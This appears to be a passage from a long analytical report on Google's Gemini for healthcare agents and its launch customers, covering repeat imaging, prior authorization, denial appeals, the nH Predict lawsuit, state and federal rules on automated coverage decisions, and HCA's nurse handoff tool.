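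The records also have to belong to him. If he has moved since the New Jersey visits, and a clerk there registered him under his middle name, a strict matching rule will miss both scans. A looser rule will find them but will sometimes also return another man's scans, which is the more dangerous mistake. If the other man's scan showed a small, harmless stone, the doctor might send this patient home with an infected, blocked kidney. Emergency departments face this problem more than most clinics because some patients arrive confused, unconscious or without identification.

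Finding the right scan may still not be enough, because the report and the images are separate. Networks can share the report, about a page of text, like any other document, but hospitals usually keep the hundreds of images from a CT scan in an archive outside the EHR. A report of "4 mm stone, left ureter" may be all the emergency doctor needs. A urologist planning to remove the stone will want to see exactly where it is, and may ask for a new scan if nobody can open the New Jersey images that night. Google does not appear to have announced a connector for image archives.

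The doctor has to see the summary before she places the order, preferably on the screen where she orders tests, so that she doesn't have to remember to check a separate window. She needs the dates, body parts and findings of the earlier scans, because a count such as "four prior CTs" would not help her much.

Even if all of this works, she may still want the scan, and she may be right. A six-month-old CT cannot show whether a stone is blocking his kidney tonight, or whether this time the pain comes from his appendix. She might also worry about being sued over a missed diagnosis, and an old scan would not remove that worry. But the history can change how likely each cause is. A man with four similar episodes, no fever and normal kidney function is a good candidate for an ultrasound, which uses no radiation and usually costs less.

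So a repeat scan isn't necessarily wasted, and D'Angelo's example doesn't establish that any of the four scans was unnecessary. If the doctor orders a fifth, the radiologist can compare it with the earlier ones to see whether the stone has moved, which improves the patient's care but doesn't save money.

### Studies of record exchange

Since long before AI agents, researchers have been testing the value of health information exchange, the sharing of records between separate organisations. They have done this mostly in emergency departments.

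The most encouraging large study is *Does health information exchange reduce redundant imaging?* (Lammers, Adler-Milstein and Kocher, 2014). It compared 37 emergency departments in California and Florida that joined an exchange between 2007 and 2010 with 410 that did not. A repeat meant the same test on the same part of the body within 30 days at an unaffiliated emergency department. In the sample, 14.7% of patients with a first CT had a repeat. Joining an exchange was associated with a fall of 8.7 percentage points in that rate, or more than half.

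The uncertainty is large, though, with a 95% confidence interval for CT of 2.7 to 14.7 points, or from about a fifth of repeat scans to all of them. The researchers knew only which hospitals had joined an exchange, not whether a doctor had opened an outside record before deciding about a scan. Hospitals that joined early may also have been changing in other ways at the same time.

In *Health information exchange and the frequency of repeat medical imaging* (2014), Vest and colleagues combined insurance claims with records of when staff opened the exchange in the area around Rochester, New York. The odds of a repeat scan within 90 days were 25% lower if someone had looked the patient up after the first scan. This is closer to D'Angelo's situation, and the smaller effect seems more believable to me than a fall of more than half.

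In *Health information exchange reduces repeated diagnostic imaging for back pain* (2013), Bailey and colleagues studied emergency patients in Memphis who returned with back pain. The odds of repeat imaging were 64% lower when staff used the exchange, but the effect on estimated costs was negligible.

Another Memphis study did find savings. Frisse and colleagues, in *The financial impact of health information exchange on emergency department care* (2012), matched visits in which staff opened the exchange with similar visits in which they did not, across 12 emergency departments. They estimated savings of $1.9 million a year, or $1.07 million after the cost of running the exchange. Fewer hospital admissions, rather than fewer scans, accounted for 97.6% of the total. The exchange may have prevented some admissions, since a doctor who sees that an abnormality on a heart tracing is three years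 old may send the patient home. But doctors also have more time to look up records for patients who are less seriously ill, and those patients are less likely to need admission anyway.

An older randomised trial in Indianapolis avoids that problem. Overhage and colleagues, in *A randomized, controlled trial of clinical information shared from another institution* (2002), gave emergency doctors at two hospitals access to outside information for some patients but not others. Charges fell by $26 per visit at one hospital and did not change significantly at the other.

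Together, the studies make it likely that doctors order fewer repeat scans when they look at outside records. The evidence that this lowers total spending is much weaker.

An agent might improve on these results by getting more doctors to look at the records. Staff in the larger Memphis study opened the exchange in only about 7% of visits, and most of them had to use a separate website. If the agent fetched the records automatically, that share could rise a lot. The benefit would probably not rise in proportion, because doctors presumably logged in for the patients whose records they expected to matter. Northwell could measure the effect fairly easily by switching the summaries on in some emergency departments a few months before others and comparing the number of CT scans.

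### The 400 people who fight denials

D'Angelo told Gioino that about 400 Northwell employees do nothing except contest insurers' denials, and that they overturn more than 90% of them.

Northwell spent $12.6 billion on salaries and benefits in 2025, or roughly $120,000 per employee. At that average, 400 people would cost about $48 million a year, nearly a fifth of Northwell's 2025 operating income. They probably cost less, because the average includes surgeons' pay. The estimate leaves out the time doctors take from other work to support appeals, and the insurers' staff who read them.

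If the 90% figure is right, most of this labour goes into getting payments that the insurers eventually agree to make. The insurer may have refused without good grounds, Northwell may have left a document out of the original claim, or the two may have disagreed about a billing code. D'Angelo did not break the figure down, and how much an agent could help depends on the reason. An agent could catch a missing document before the claim goes out, which would save both sides the argument. If an insurer refuses valid claims, the agent can do little except make each appeal cheaper.

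It is also unclear whether the 90% refers to all denials or only to those that Northwell chooses to contest. If it means all of them, Northwell has little left to win, and the agent's value lies in saving time. If Northwell contests only the strong or expensive cases, cheaper appeals would let it pursue small ones that it now writes off. That would raise both its revenue and insurers' spending. The 400 employees might then stay just as busy because they would have more appeals to handle.

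### Who gets the savings

According to Fortune's headline on Gioino's article, hospitals like Northwell hope Gemini will lower patients' medical bills. Even if the agent saves money, most of the savings could go to someone other than patients.

If Northwell avoids a CT scan with a negotiated price of $1,000, a patient who has met his deductible and pays 20% of the price saves $200, and his insurer saves $800. A patient whose plan charges a flat fee for an emergency visit saves nothing. Northwell loses $1,000 in revenue and saves very little, because it has already paid for the scanner and the night staff. A hospital with a 1.2% margin therefore has little financial reason to look hard for old scans, whatever its doctors would prefer.

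The incentive is better where the hospital gets a fixed payment, as it does from Medicare for most stays. That payment generally covers the emergency tests that led to the stay, so Northwell keeps the saving if it skips a scan for such a patient, but the patient's deductible for the stay remains the same.

Insurers could pass their savings on through lower premiums. The health research group KFF, whose figures Gioino cites, put the average family premium for employer coverage at $28,303 in 2026, of which workers paid $7,471. If joined records cut that premium by 1% and workers kept paying the same share, a worker would save about $75 a year. None of the studies of record exchange gives good reason to expect a cut that large.

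Savings on staff reach patients even less directly, because Northwell's contracts with insurers set its prices, and a more efficient billing office does not lower them. Northwell could reasonably spend the savings on nurses or the Epic project. If Gemini halved the cost of the 400 denial staff, Northwell would save $24 million a year. Its patient revenue was $17.8 billion in 2025, so using all of the savings to lower prices would cut them by a little over 0.1%, or about $7 on a $5,000 bill.

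## Highmark Health and prior authorization

Highmark Health, based in Pittsburgh, owns a Blue Cross Blue Shield insurer and the hospitals of the Allegheny Health Network, so it employs both those who request prior authorization and those who decide on the requests. A few years ago, Highmark asked its clinicians what it should fix after prior authorization. Its president, Karen Hanlon, told Gioino that "universally they said nothing else", and that they wanted Highmark to keep working on prior authorization.

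Because Highmark Health owns both an insurer and hospitals, it can redesign the whole prior authorization process, but only for its own members treated at its own hospitals. Its Allegheny hospitals also treat patients who have other insurers, and its members also go to other hospitals, including those of UPMC, Highmark's big local rival.

### From order to appeal

Insurers use prior authorization to avoid paying for care that is unnecessary or has a cheaper alternative. When a doctor orders a treatment, test or drug, someone at the practice has to find out whether the patient's plan requires approval. Henry's *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises* reports that 62% of physicians said this is often hard to determine for medical services. Staff then collect evidence from the chart and send the request through the insurer's portal, by fax, by phone or from the EHR.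 The phone is still the most common method for medical services.

At the insurer, software may approve simple requests immediately. Otherwise, a nurse usually compares the request with the insurer's medical policy, which lists the conditions under which the plan covers a treatment. The nurse can approve a request that meets the policy and passes a doubtful one to a physician who works for the insurer. The insurer then approves the request, asks for more documents or denies it. Google Cloud (2023) reported that the process takes 10 days on average, citing the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

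After a denial, the doctor can ask for a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with a physician at the insurer. The practice or the patient can also appeal. Someone at the insurer who did not make the original decision then reviews the case, and if the appeal fails, most patients can go to an independent reviewer. Even after approving a procedure, the insurer may refuse to pay the claim if, for example, the surgeon performs a different operation.

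### A request for a knee replacement

Suppose the woman with the painful knee is 61 and has Highmark insurance through her employer. Her surgeon works at an Allegheny hospital and wants to replace the knee. A nurse asks the agent to prepare the request. The policy and findings below are invented but resemble real ones.

| What the policy requires | What the agent finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An X-ray from the past six months showing severe arthritis | A radiology report from September | Met |
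| Pain that limits daily activities | The surgeon's note that she cannot climb stairs | Met |
| A trial of anti-inflammatory drugs, or a medical reason to avoid them | Apixaban on the cardiologist's medication list | Probably met |
| 12 weeks of physical therapy in the past year | A referral and the note from one visit | Documents missing |

HelenTech says that in the hospital's half of the prior authorization skill, the agent arranges the chart evidence according to the insurer's policy and flags missing documents before anyone submits the request.

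The drug requirement shows why a language model is useful here. Her chart contains no note that she cannot take ibuprofen, so the agent has to connect the exception in the policy to the added risk of taking anti-inflammatory drugs with a blood thinner such as apixaban. Ordinary form-filling software would probably have left the box empty. Making that connection is a medical judgement, so the surgeon should confirm it.

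The nurse phones the physical therapy clinic, which faxes its records. The records show 11 sessions over 10 weeks, after which the therapist stopped treatment because the exercises were making the pain worse. If the agent writes that the patient "completed a course of physical therapy", the statement has a source but is misleading. A nurse who opens the source has to compare the dates with the policy to notice that two weeks are missing.

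Suppose she corrects the sentence, adds the therapist's reason and sends the request. The insurer's agent then reports to the insurer's nurse that the patient has met three requirements and done 10 of the 12 weeks of therapy, and links to the documents and the policy. The nurse cannot approve the request under the policy, so she passes it to a physician.

The physician decides, but the agent's summary can influence the decision. A physician who reads "Physical therapy requirement not met" may quickly deny the request. One who reads "Stopped after 10 weeks because exercise worsened the pain" may approve it, since two more weeks of the same exercises would be pointless. Both statements are accurate, and the agent can cite a source for either. A recommendation from the agent could also influence the physician. Google Cloud has published a design for insurers in which AI models help produce recommendations,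 but published accounts of the new skill don't mention them.

Suppose the physician denies the request. The hospital's agent drafts an appeal that quotes the therapist's note, the surgeon checks and signs it, and another physician at Highmark approves the operation. The patient has waited perhaps three more weeks because of a fact that was already in the original request.

Highmark could avoid much of this by running the insurer's check before the hospital submits anything. It is already working with Abridge, an ambient scribe company, on a similar approach that would handle prior authorization in real time during the patient's visit (Abridge, 2025). The surgeon could then learn about the missing therapy records while the patient was still in the room.

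Highmark would not need Google for such a system, because Anthropic also offers a prior authorization skill. The harder part is getting an insurer to tell a hospital in advance exactly what it will accept, and Highmark is unusually well placed to do that.

### How much of the 13 hours an agent could save

In the American Medical Association's 2025 survey, practices completed an average of 40 prior authorizations per physician per week. The AMA reported that these took the physician and staff a combined 13 hours, or 19.5 minutes per request.

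An agent that reads charts can't do all of that work, because staff would still have to wait on hold, chase outside records and arrange peer-to-peer calls. If it could, and a person only had to check its draft, it would save 40 × (19.5 − c) / 60 hours per week, where c is the minutes needed for each check. The right-hand column below is based on an illustrative assumption that the agent takes over 12 of the 19.5 minutes.

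| Minutes to check each draft | Hours saved per week if the agent does everything else | Hours saved per week if the agent takes over 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 15 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

On the more cautious assumption, a practice saves no time if a check takes 12 minutes or more. Properly checking the knee replacement request means opening four or five documents and comparing dates, which could easily take 10 minutes. Checking a repeat prescription might take one. An agent could therefore save a lot of time on simple requests but very little on the complicated ones that staff presumably complain about most.

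The survey cannot show how many requests are simple. According to the list of survey questions (AMA, 2026), physicians gave their "best estimate" of the number of requests in the past week and the hours spent on them. The question combines prescriptions with medical services. Physicians also had to estimate their staff's time, much of which they do not see.

West's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge* reports that the survey put 44 questions to 600 specialists and 400 primary care doctors in December 2025. For the 2024 survey, the AMA took its sample from a panel run by Medscape, a medical website, and accepted only physicians who complete prior authorizations in a typical week. If it did the same in 2025, the average of 40 requests covers only doctors who deal with prior authorization. The 2024 results were almost identical, at 39 requests and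 13 hours. This suggests the answers are stable, though doctors may overestimate by the same amount every year. The AMA also campaigns against prior authorization as insurers now practise it.

In the AMA's 2025 survey, 32% of physicians said insurers often or always deny their requests. Records from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, show 3.2 million denials out of nearly 50 million requests in 2023, or about 6%, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different insurers and years, and the AMA's includes prescriptions. Doctors are also more likely to remember denials than approvals, which may raise the survey figure.

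An agent may help patients most with appeals. Only one in five physicians in the 2024 survey said they always appeal. Their common reasons for not appealing were that they did not expect to win (67%) and that they lacked the staff or time (more than half). Yet more than 80% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed in 2023 were overturned. People appealed only about 12% of denials, which left roughly 2.8 million unchallenged. Those cases were probably weaker on average, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them were hopeless. If an agent drafted appeals that took 10 minutes to check, many of these denials would be worth appealing.

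### Highmark's results with Sidekick

Axios (2025) reported that about 14,000 of Highmark's 40,000 employees had Google-based tools in April 2025. Highmark's chief data officer, Richard Clarke, said it was using agents for call centres, prior authorizations and visit notes.

*Helping healthcare move from data to agentic action* (Gupta, 2026) reports that use of Sidekick, Highmark Health's general assistant for employees, grew from one million prompts to more than six million in just over a year. It also reports that Highmark had 74 active use cases, 31 more than a year earlier, and that Sidekick delivered "a calculated $27.9 million in AI-enabled value" in 2025.

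Gupta did not explain the calculation. The total is about $700 per Highmark employee. If most of the six million prompts date from 2025, it is roughly $5 per prompt, or the cost of six minutes' work at $50 an hour. That is believable for a tool that drafts letters and searches policies. But if Highmark multiplied prompts by minutes saved, the total is the value of employees' time rather than a reduction in spending. An employee who uses the saved time for other work may be more productive, but the payroll stays the same.

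The figure is also weak evidence about prior authorization. Gupta's examples of newer Sidekick features include simulated focus groups, shared workbooks and first drafts of research protocols, none of which involve insurance requests. Better evidence for Gemini's skill would be the time from order to decision, the share of requests returned for missing documents, and the share of denials that Highmark later reverses. Highmark has all three for its own members at Allegheny, from both the hospital and the insurer, so it could publish a better study than almost any other customer.

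### Faster approvals and cheaper denials

The case for using AI in coverage decisions is strong when a request clearly meets the policy. Medicare Advantage plans eventually approve more than nine in 10 requests, so most of the waiting is for care that will be approved. Software that gave the same answer in two minutes would spare many patients a delay. In the AMA's survey, 95% of physicians said prior authorization delays necessary care. It makes sense to let software approve requests but require a person for denials, because a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money.

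But AI can also make denials cheaper. An insurer that has to pay a physician for 15 minutes of work to refuse a request has some reason to refuse only when it matters. It has less reason to hold back if software prepares the refusal and the physician only signs it. Potter describes a lawsuit over PxDx, a system that, according to the complaint, let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches at about one a second, with a doctor at least formally involved in every denial.

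Six in 10 physicians told the AMA they were concerned that insurers' use of AI would increase denials. This result doesn't show whether AI increases them, and the question mentioned only the risk. About three-quarters also said denials had risen over the past five years, a period that began before insurers had today's language models.

Hospitals are automating too. Gupta reported that Waystar, the healthcare payments company, had helped providers prevent more than $15 billion in denied claims and cut the time its clients spend on appeals and documentation by 90%. These are a vendor's figures, published by its partner. If they are roughly right, insurers will receive many more appeals and will probably buy software to read them. An insurer might then ask for more documents, which the hospital's software would supply. Both sides would pay for every round while the patient waited. Northwell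 already pays for a manual version of this process, with about 400 people contesting denials.

Google sells to both hospitals and insurers and charges some customers by use, so it would earn more from longer disputes between them. But a hospital and an insurer whose agents read the same policy should disagree less about whether a document is missing. They could then spend their time on real disagreements, such as whether 10 weeks of painful exercise is enough.

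Highmark has less reason than most insurers to deny requests. When it denies a member an operation at its own hospital, the insurer's saving is the hospital's lost revenue, so the group saves only the cost of providing the operation. If the denial is appealed, the group pays for the work on both sides. If nearly every knee replacement request from Allegheny ends in approval, the cheapest solution is to stop requiring them. Some insurers already exempt doctors with good records, a practice known as gold carding, but only 5% of physicians told the AMA that they had a contract with such a plan. According to West, California passed a law in October 2025 that phases out prior authorization for services with high approval rates.

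### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known case about automated coverage decisions concerns care after a hospital stay. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

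His estate and others sued in November 2023. The proposed class action alleges that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps staff plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

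nH Predict is not a language model. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. Gemini's skill compares documents with a written policy and cites both, so a reviewer can check its work more easily. A prediction that a patient needs 17 days has no passage to open.

However, management can misuse either kind of tool. Potter writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, employees were allowed to disagree with the software but had good reason not to. An insurer could create the same problem with Gemini by giving its reviewers a quota.

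News stories often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The lawsuit bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that patients won, and also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The error rate among the other 9,980 denials cannot be inferred from those appeals.

In February 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims. The remaining claims depend on UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, which say that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The patients may therefore need to prove only that the algorithm replaced the people named in the contract, not that it was inaccurate.

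In September 2025, the court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the early exchange of evidence to the named patients. In March 2026, a magistrate judge granted, in full or in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to disclose their experts on class certification, the decision on whether they can sue on behalf of all affected members (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

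In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs want damages to include the extra amount members paid for insurance that allegedly did not deliver what it promised. UnitedHealth wants to add a filed-rate defence, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth could have raised this defence months earlier. The case was still unresolved when Potter reviewed it in late September. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action.

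### Laws that require a human decision

Several states have passed laws that prevent software from denying care on its own. Since January 2025, California has required a physician or another qualified professional to make any decision that denies, delays or changes care based on medical necessity. Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review these denials personally. Maryland and Nebraska have also restricted insurers' use of AI.

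The insurer's half of Gemini's skill appears to fit these laws as long as a reviewer actually makes the decision. Under the Texas wording, however, a lawyer could argue that the software made part of the decision if the agent reports that a requirement is not met and a physician agrees after 20 seconds. The laws generally do not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case. To show that physicians really review cases, an insurer could log which documents they opened and how often they disagreed with the agent.

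State laws also do not protect many patients. They generally do not apply when an employer pays its workers' medical costs itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan, an arrangement that covers most Americans with employer insurance. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. For those plans, CMS requires a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review denials based on medical necessity, and says an algorithm cannot replace an assessment of the individual patient.

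More than 60 insurers promised in June 2025 that a qualified clinician would review all such denials. In the AMA's survey, only 24% of physicians agreed that this was happening. Most physicians cannot see who reviewed a request, so this result is better evidence that they distrust insurers than that insurers broke the promise.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has used little prior authorization and received fewer than 400,000 requests in 2023. CMS is now testing more of it through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS planned to run it for six years.

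WISeR covers a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, some nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. The surgery is a reasonable target, since trials have found that it does little for most of these patients. Technology companies use AI to help review prior authorization requests, but only a clinician can refuse one. A provider can skip the request, but then faces a review before Medicare pays.

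The most disputed feature is that CMS pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to refuse care. CMS adjusts the payments for the quality of the companies' work and lets providers resubmit refused requests. Those safeguards should help, but a flat fee per review would have removed much of the problem. The pilot does not include Pennsylvania, so it affects few of Allegheny's patients.

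### The federal deadlines in 2026 and 2027

A federal rule from January 2024 addresses the speed of prior authorization decisions. The rule, which does not cover drugs, applies to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the Children's Health Insurance Program and, for most of its provisions, plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Since 1 January 2026, most of these payers have had to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days. They must also give a specific reason for each denial and publish their approval and denial rates every year.

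By the next deadline, 1 January 2027, these payers must offer a FHIR interface that lets a provider's software check whether a service needs approval, look up which documents the payer requires, send the request and receive the decision. That would replace several of the phone calls and portal visits that now take up staff time.

It would also do some of the agent's work without a language model. If Highmark's system returns a list of four requirements, the hospital's agent does not have to find and interpret the right policy. It still has to search the chart, find the apixaban and read the therapist's notes. A language model is best suited to that part, and staff can check the result against the insurer's own list.

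The rule does not cover the woman with the painful knee, because she has insurance through her employer. She has to rely on the insurers' voluntary pledge, which has similar dates. According to Henry, the insurers, including the Blue Cross Blue Shield plans, promised to require approval for fewer services by 1 January 2026 and to standardise electronic requests by 1 January 2027. Only a third of the physicians in the AMA's survey expected the pledge to make a meaningful difference.

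## HCA Healthcare and the other launch customers

HCA Healthcare is the largest for-profit hospital chain in the US, with about 190 hospitals and 2,500 outpatient sites. It operates in 19 states and the United Kingdom (HCA Healthcare, 2026). It reported revenue of $19.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 (HCA Healthcare, 2026), nearly as much as Northwell took in during all of 2025. HCA has worked with Google since 2021, long enough to see how some of their announced projects turned out.

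### The nurse handoff tool

Google Cloud (2021) announced a multi-year partnership to build a data analytics platform for HCA. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Miliard's *HCA enters new partnership with Google Cloud*. In KFF's podcast interview *AI at Scale* (2026), HCA's chief transformation officer, Michael Schlosser, described the platform HCA built, a store on Google Cloud that organises the group's data for analysts and AI models.

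Google Cloud (2023) then announced that HCA would use generative AI for clinical documentation. One early project dealt with the nurse handoff, in which a nurse finishing a 12-hour shift briefs the next nurse on a patient. HCA nurses do this about 60,000 times a day. They usually prepare by searching the chart and writing notes by hand, and a forgotten detail can harm the patient. HCA estimated that this work takes its nurses 10 million hours a year, according to Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?*. That is about 100 hours for each of its 99,000 nurses, or perhaps 40 minutes a shift for a full-time nurse.

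Nurse Handoff, the app HCA built with Google, uses a Gemini model to read the chart and summarise the patient's stay. The nurse sees the record and the AI's text side by side. During development, nurses did mock handoffs with de-identified patient data and marked whatever was wrong, missing or unnecessary. The engineers then revised and retested the system dozens of times. The task is similar to chart synthesis in Gemini for healthcare, so HCA's experience is useful evidence of how that skill might work on a ward.

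The tool has spread slowly. Nurses at two hospitals were testing it in March 2024, according to Healthcare Brew's *HCA Healthcare pilots Google AI to aid handoff documentation* (2024). Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role* (2025) reported that it was live in eight hospitals by late 2025, with a wider rollout planned for the coming year. In May 2026 it was in 12, about 6% of HCA's hospitals. Some wards in those hospitals may not have it. HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators* (2026) counted just over 40 units using it in the first eight hospitals, about five per hospital.

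Part of the delay is technical. Engineers can force the data feeds to work for a pilot, but HCA expects to use the tool about 24 million times a year. Schlosser said the underlying data needed more work before the wider rollout, and expected that rollout to start in mid-summer 2026. HCA does not appear to have published a newer hospital count, so it is unclear whether the rollout started then.

### An 83% fall in safety events

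HCA Healthcare's *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which safety events related to shift handoffs fell by 83%. Schlosser said reports of such events fell by 80%, and that many of the events were near misses.

This is encouraging, but HCA does not appear to have published the study's design or the number of events. A fall from six reports to one would also be an 83% drop, and could plausibly be chance. Reports also depend on somebody noticing a problem. If a summary leaves out a drug reaction and neither nurse spots the gap, nobody files a report. Engineers and managers were also paying close attention to handoffs on the pilot wards, and that attention may have improved the handoffs anyway.

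Nurses at one facility rated the tool 86% factual and 90% helpful, but Google did not explain what "86% factual" means. If 14% of summaries contained an error, HCA would get about 8,400 faulty summaries a day once every nurse used the tool. If 14% of individual statements were wrong, nearly every long summary would contain a mistake. The 2025 study reported a 95% rating, which apparently covers coherence, conciseness and helpfulness as well as accuracy.

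HCA probably has better data than the ratings, because nurses can press a button in the app to report an invented fact, an error or an important omission. Other hospitals would learn much more from the number of these reports per 1,000 handoffs than from the ratings, although the count would exclude errors that nobody noticed.

### Visit notes and the move to Commure

HCA's other early project with Google's AI was drafting visit notes. Its emergency departments used an ambient scribe from Augmedix that ran on Google's generative AI, according to *Google-powered nurse handoff gains traction at HCA* in Becker's Hospital Review. In October 2024, HCA chose Commure, which had just bought Augmedix, to develop a scribe for use across its network (Ross, 2024, Nashville Business Journal).

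Commure's scribe has spread much faster than Nurse Handoff. By May 2026, 67 hospitals were using it for about 200,000 notes a month, and HCA expected to reach about 105 hospitals by the end of the year. In HCA's emergency rooms, 81% of doctors and other providers had adopted it.

Schlosser said it saves doctors 60 to 90 minutes per 12-hour shift, several times the 16 minutes a day in the five-hospital study that Mass General Brigham described. He did not explain how HCA measured the saving, and HCA has a small investment in Commure. Emergency and hospital doctors may also save more time than doctors in clinics. The share of notes that doctors sign within 24 hours has risen from about 67% to almost 90%, which is firmer evidence because it does not rely on anyone's estimate of their own time.

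It is unclear whether Commure's product still uses Google's models. Google Cloud's partner page still lists creating notes from conversations between clinicians and patients as joint work with HCA, so the page does not reliably show who supplies the product now.

### HCA's plans for Gemini for healthcare

HCA does not appear to have said which tasks it wants Gemini for healthcare to do, how many employees have access, or whether any have started using it.

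HCA, the largest hospital group on Google's list, keeps its charts in MEDITECH, which Google's launch connectors do not cover, so it may be unable to use the ready-made chart connectors at most of its sites. HCA is unlikely to switch to Epic soon, because it plans to finish moving its MEDITECH hospitals to a newer version, Expanse, by the end of 2028.

HCA could get round this by linking the agent to its data platform on Google Cloud. Nurse Handoff already shows that a Gemini model can work with HCA's records after enough custom engineering. But new notes and test results would have to reach the platform within minutes, or the agent's summaries would be out of date.

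HCA may use the agents for billing and insurance work first. Its finance chief, Michael Marks, said in 2025 that administrative projects had shown "the shortest pathway to value". Schlosser said Nurse Handoff brings little direct financial return, and that HCA balances such projects with ones that do bring a direct return, in areas such as billing and supplies. An agent that wins back denied payments would be easier to justify financially than one that prepares charts.

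Schlosser also said HCA's nurses already receive too many alerts, and described tools that failed because staff had to open another app outside their normal work. A separate Gemini window could fail for the same reason, even if its summaries are good.

HCA's most ambitious agent project is with OpenAI. In January, OpenAI (2026) named HCA among the first organisations to receive its hospital product. The two companies are also developing agents to coordinate a hospital's daily work. For example, an agent might prompt a physical therapist to go to the sixth floor first, because a patient there cannot go home until the therapist has seen her. Schlosser called this a "moonshot" and hoped to have something to pilot later in 2026. Google calls Gemini for healthcare an orchestration layer, so HCA is working on related ideas with two competitors.

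### The seven launch customers

Executives at Northwell and Highmark have described the problems they want Gemini to solve. Optum, Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, Hartford HealthCare and Stanford School of Medicine do not appear to have done so publicly. Google named all seven as customers of a preview, but it is unclear how far any of them has progressed beyond that. The table lists what is known of their other AI work.

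| Launch customer | What it is | Earlier work with Google | Other AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA Healthcare | For-profit hospital chain | Data platform, and a handoff tool in 12 hospitals by May 2026 | OpenAI, Commure, GE HealthCare |
| Northwell Health | Health system | Collaboration announced in 2022 | Abridge |
| Highmark Health | Insurer with its own hospitals | Google-based tools for about 14,000 employees by April 2025 | Abridge |
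| Hartford HealthCare | Health system | Google Cloud customer | Unclear |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts | Insurer | Unclear | Unclear |
| Optum | Health services company | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stanford School of Medicine | Medical school | Unclear | Unclear |

Optum's entry is the hardest to interpret because the company, part of UnitedHealth Group, runs clinics, manages drug benefits, and sells software and billing services to hospitals and insurers. Its doctors might use Gemini to summarise charts, or its staff might use it to process other companies' claims. These uses carry very different risks, and UnitedHealth is already defending the nH Predict lawsuit over automated coverage decisions. It would be useful to know whether Optum plans to use the agent for medical necessity review.

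The skills for medical necessity review and benefit determination would suit Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts best. The insurer could start with benefit questions, where a member-service worker can check the arithmetic, and leave coverage reviews until later. It is unclear whether it has chosen either skill.

Hartford HealthCare was a Google Cloud customer before the launch, and Google Cloud quotes it praising the partnership on an older page. This doesn't show that its nurses used AI agents, since a hospital can use Google Cloud just for data storage.

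Stanford School of Medicine trains doctors, does research and employs physicians who treat patients, so its interest in Gemini could be a research project with 20 users or a tool for hundreds of clinicians. Stanford has also built its own chart-reading tool. Stanford Medicine Children's Health, a separate organisation, is an early user of OpenAI's product, so it would be wrong to say that "Stanford" has chosen either company.

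Some of the seven may have helped design the product. Pennic reports that Google developed it with academic medical centres, health plans and health systems. This could improve the product, since its future users can point out bad assumptions early. But an organisation trying a product it advised on is weaker evidence of quality than one buying it after comparing several finished products.

### Customer lists and market share

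Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* lists eight early adopters for OpenAI, and Google's list has seven. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead, because a hospital group can easily use one company's model for handoffs and another's for administrative letters. HCA is on both lists, and Northwell and Highmark also work with Abridge. A Google sale can even bring revenue to a rival, if the customer runs the agent on an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

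A customer list also doesn't show how widely each customer uses a product. In May 2026, HCA was a customer of both Google and Commure, but the Google-based handoff tool was in 12 hospitals and Commure's scribe was in 67. Vendors choose which customers to name, and have little reason to mention hospitals that tried a product and stopped. Existing customers may also try a new product mainly because it is convenient. HCA already stores its data with Google, so testing a Google agent is probably easier than starting with an unfamiliar supplier.

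Contract values would be better evidence if they separated the agent from storage and other cloud services. Google's published revenue can't substitute for them, because a single contract would barely change it. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in a recent quarter, according to Constantin. A $30 million-a-year contract for Gemini for healthcare, which would be large for a product this new, would add only about 0.02% to quarterly revenue.

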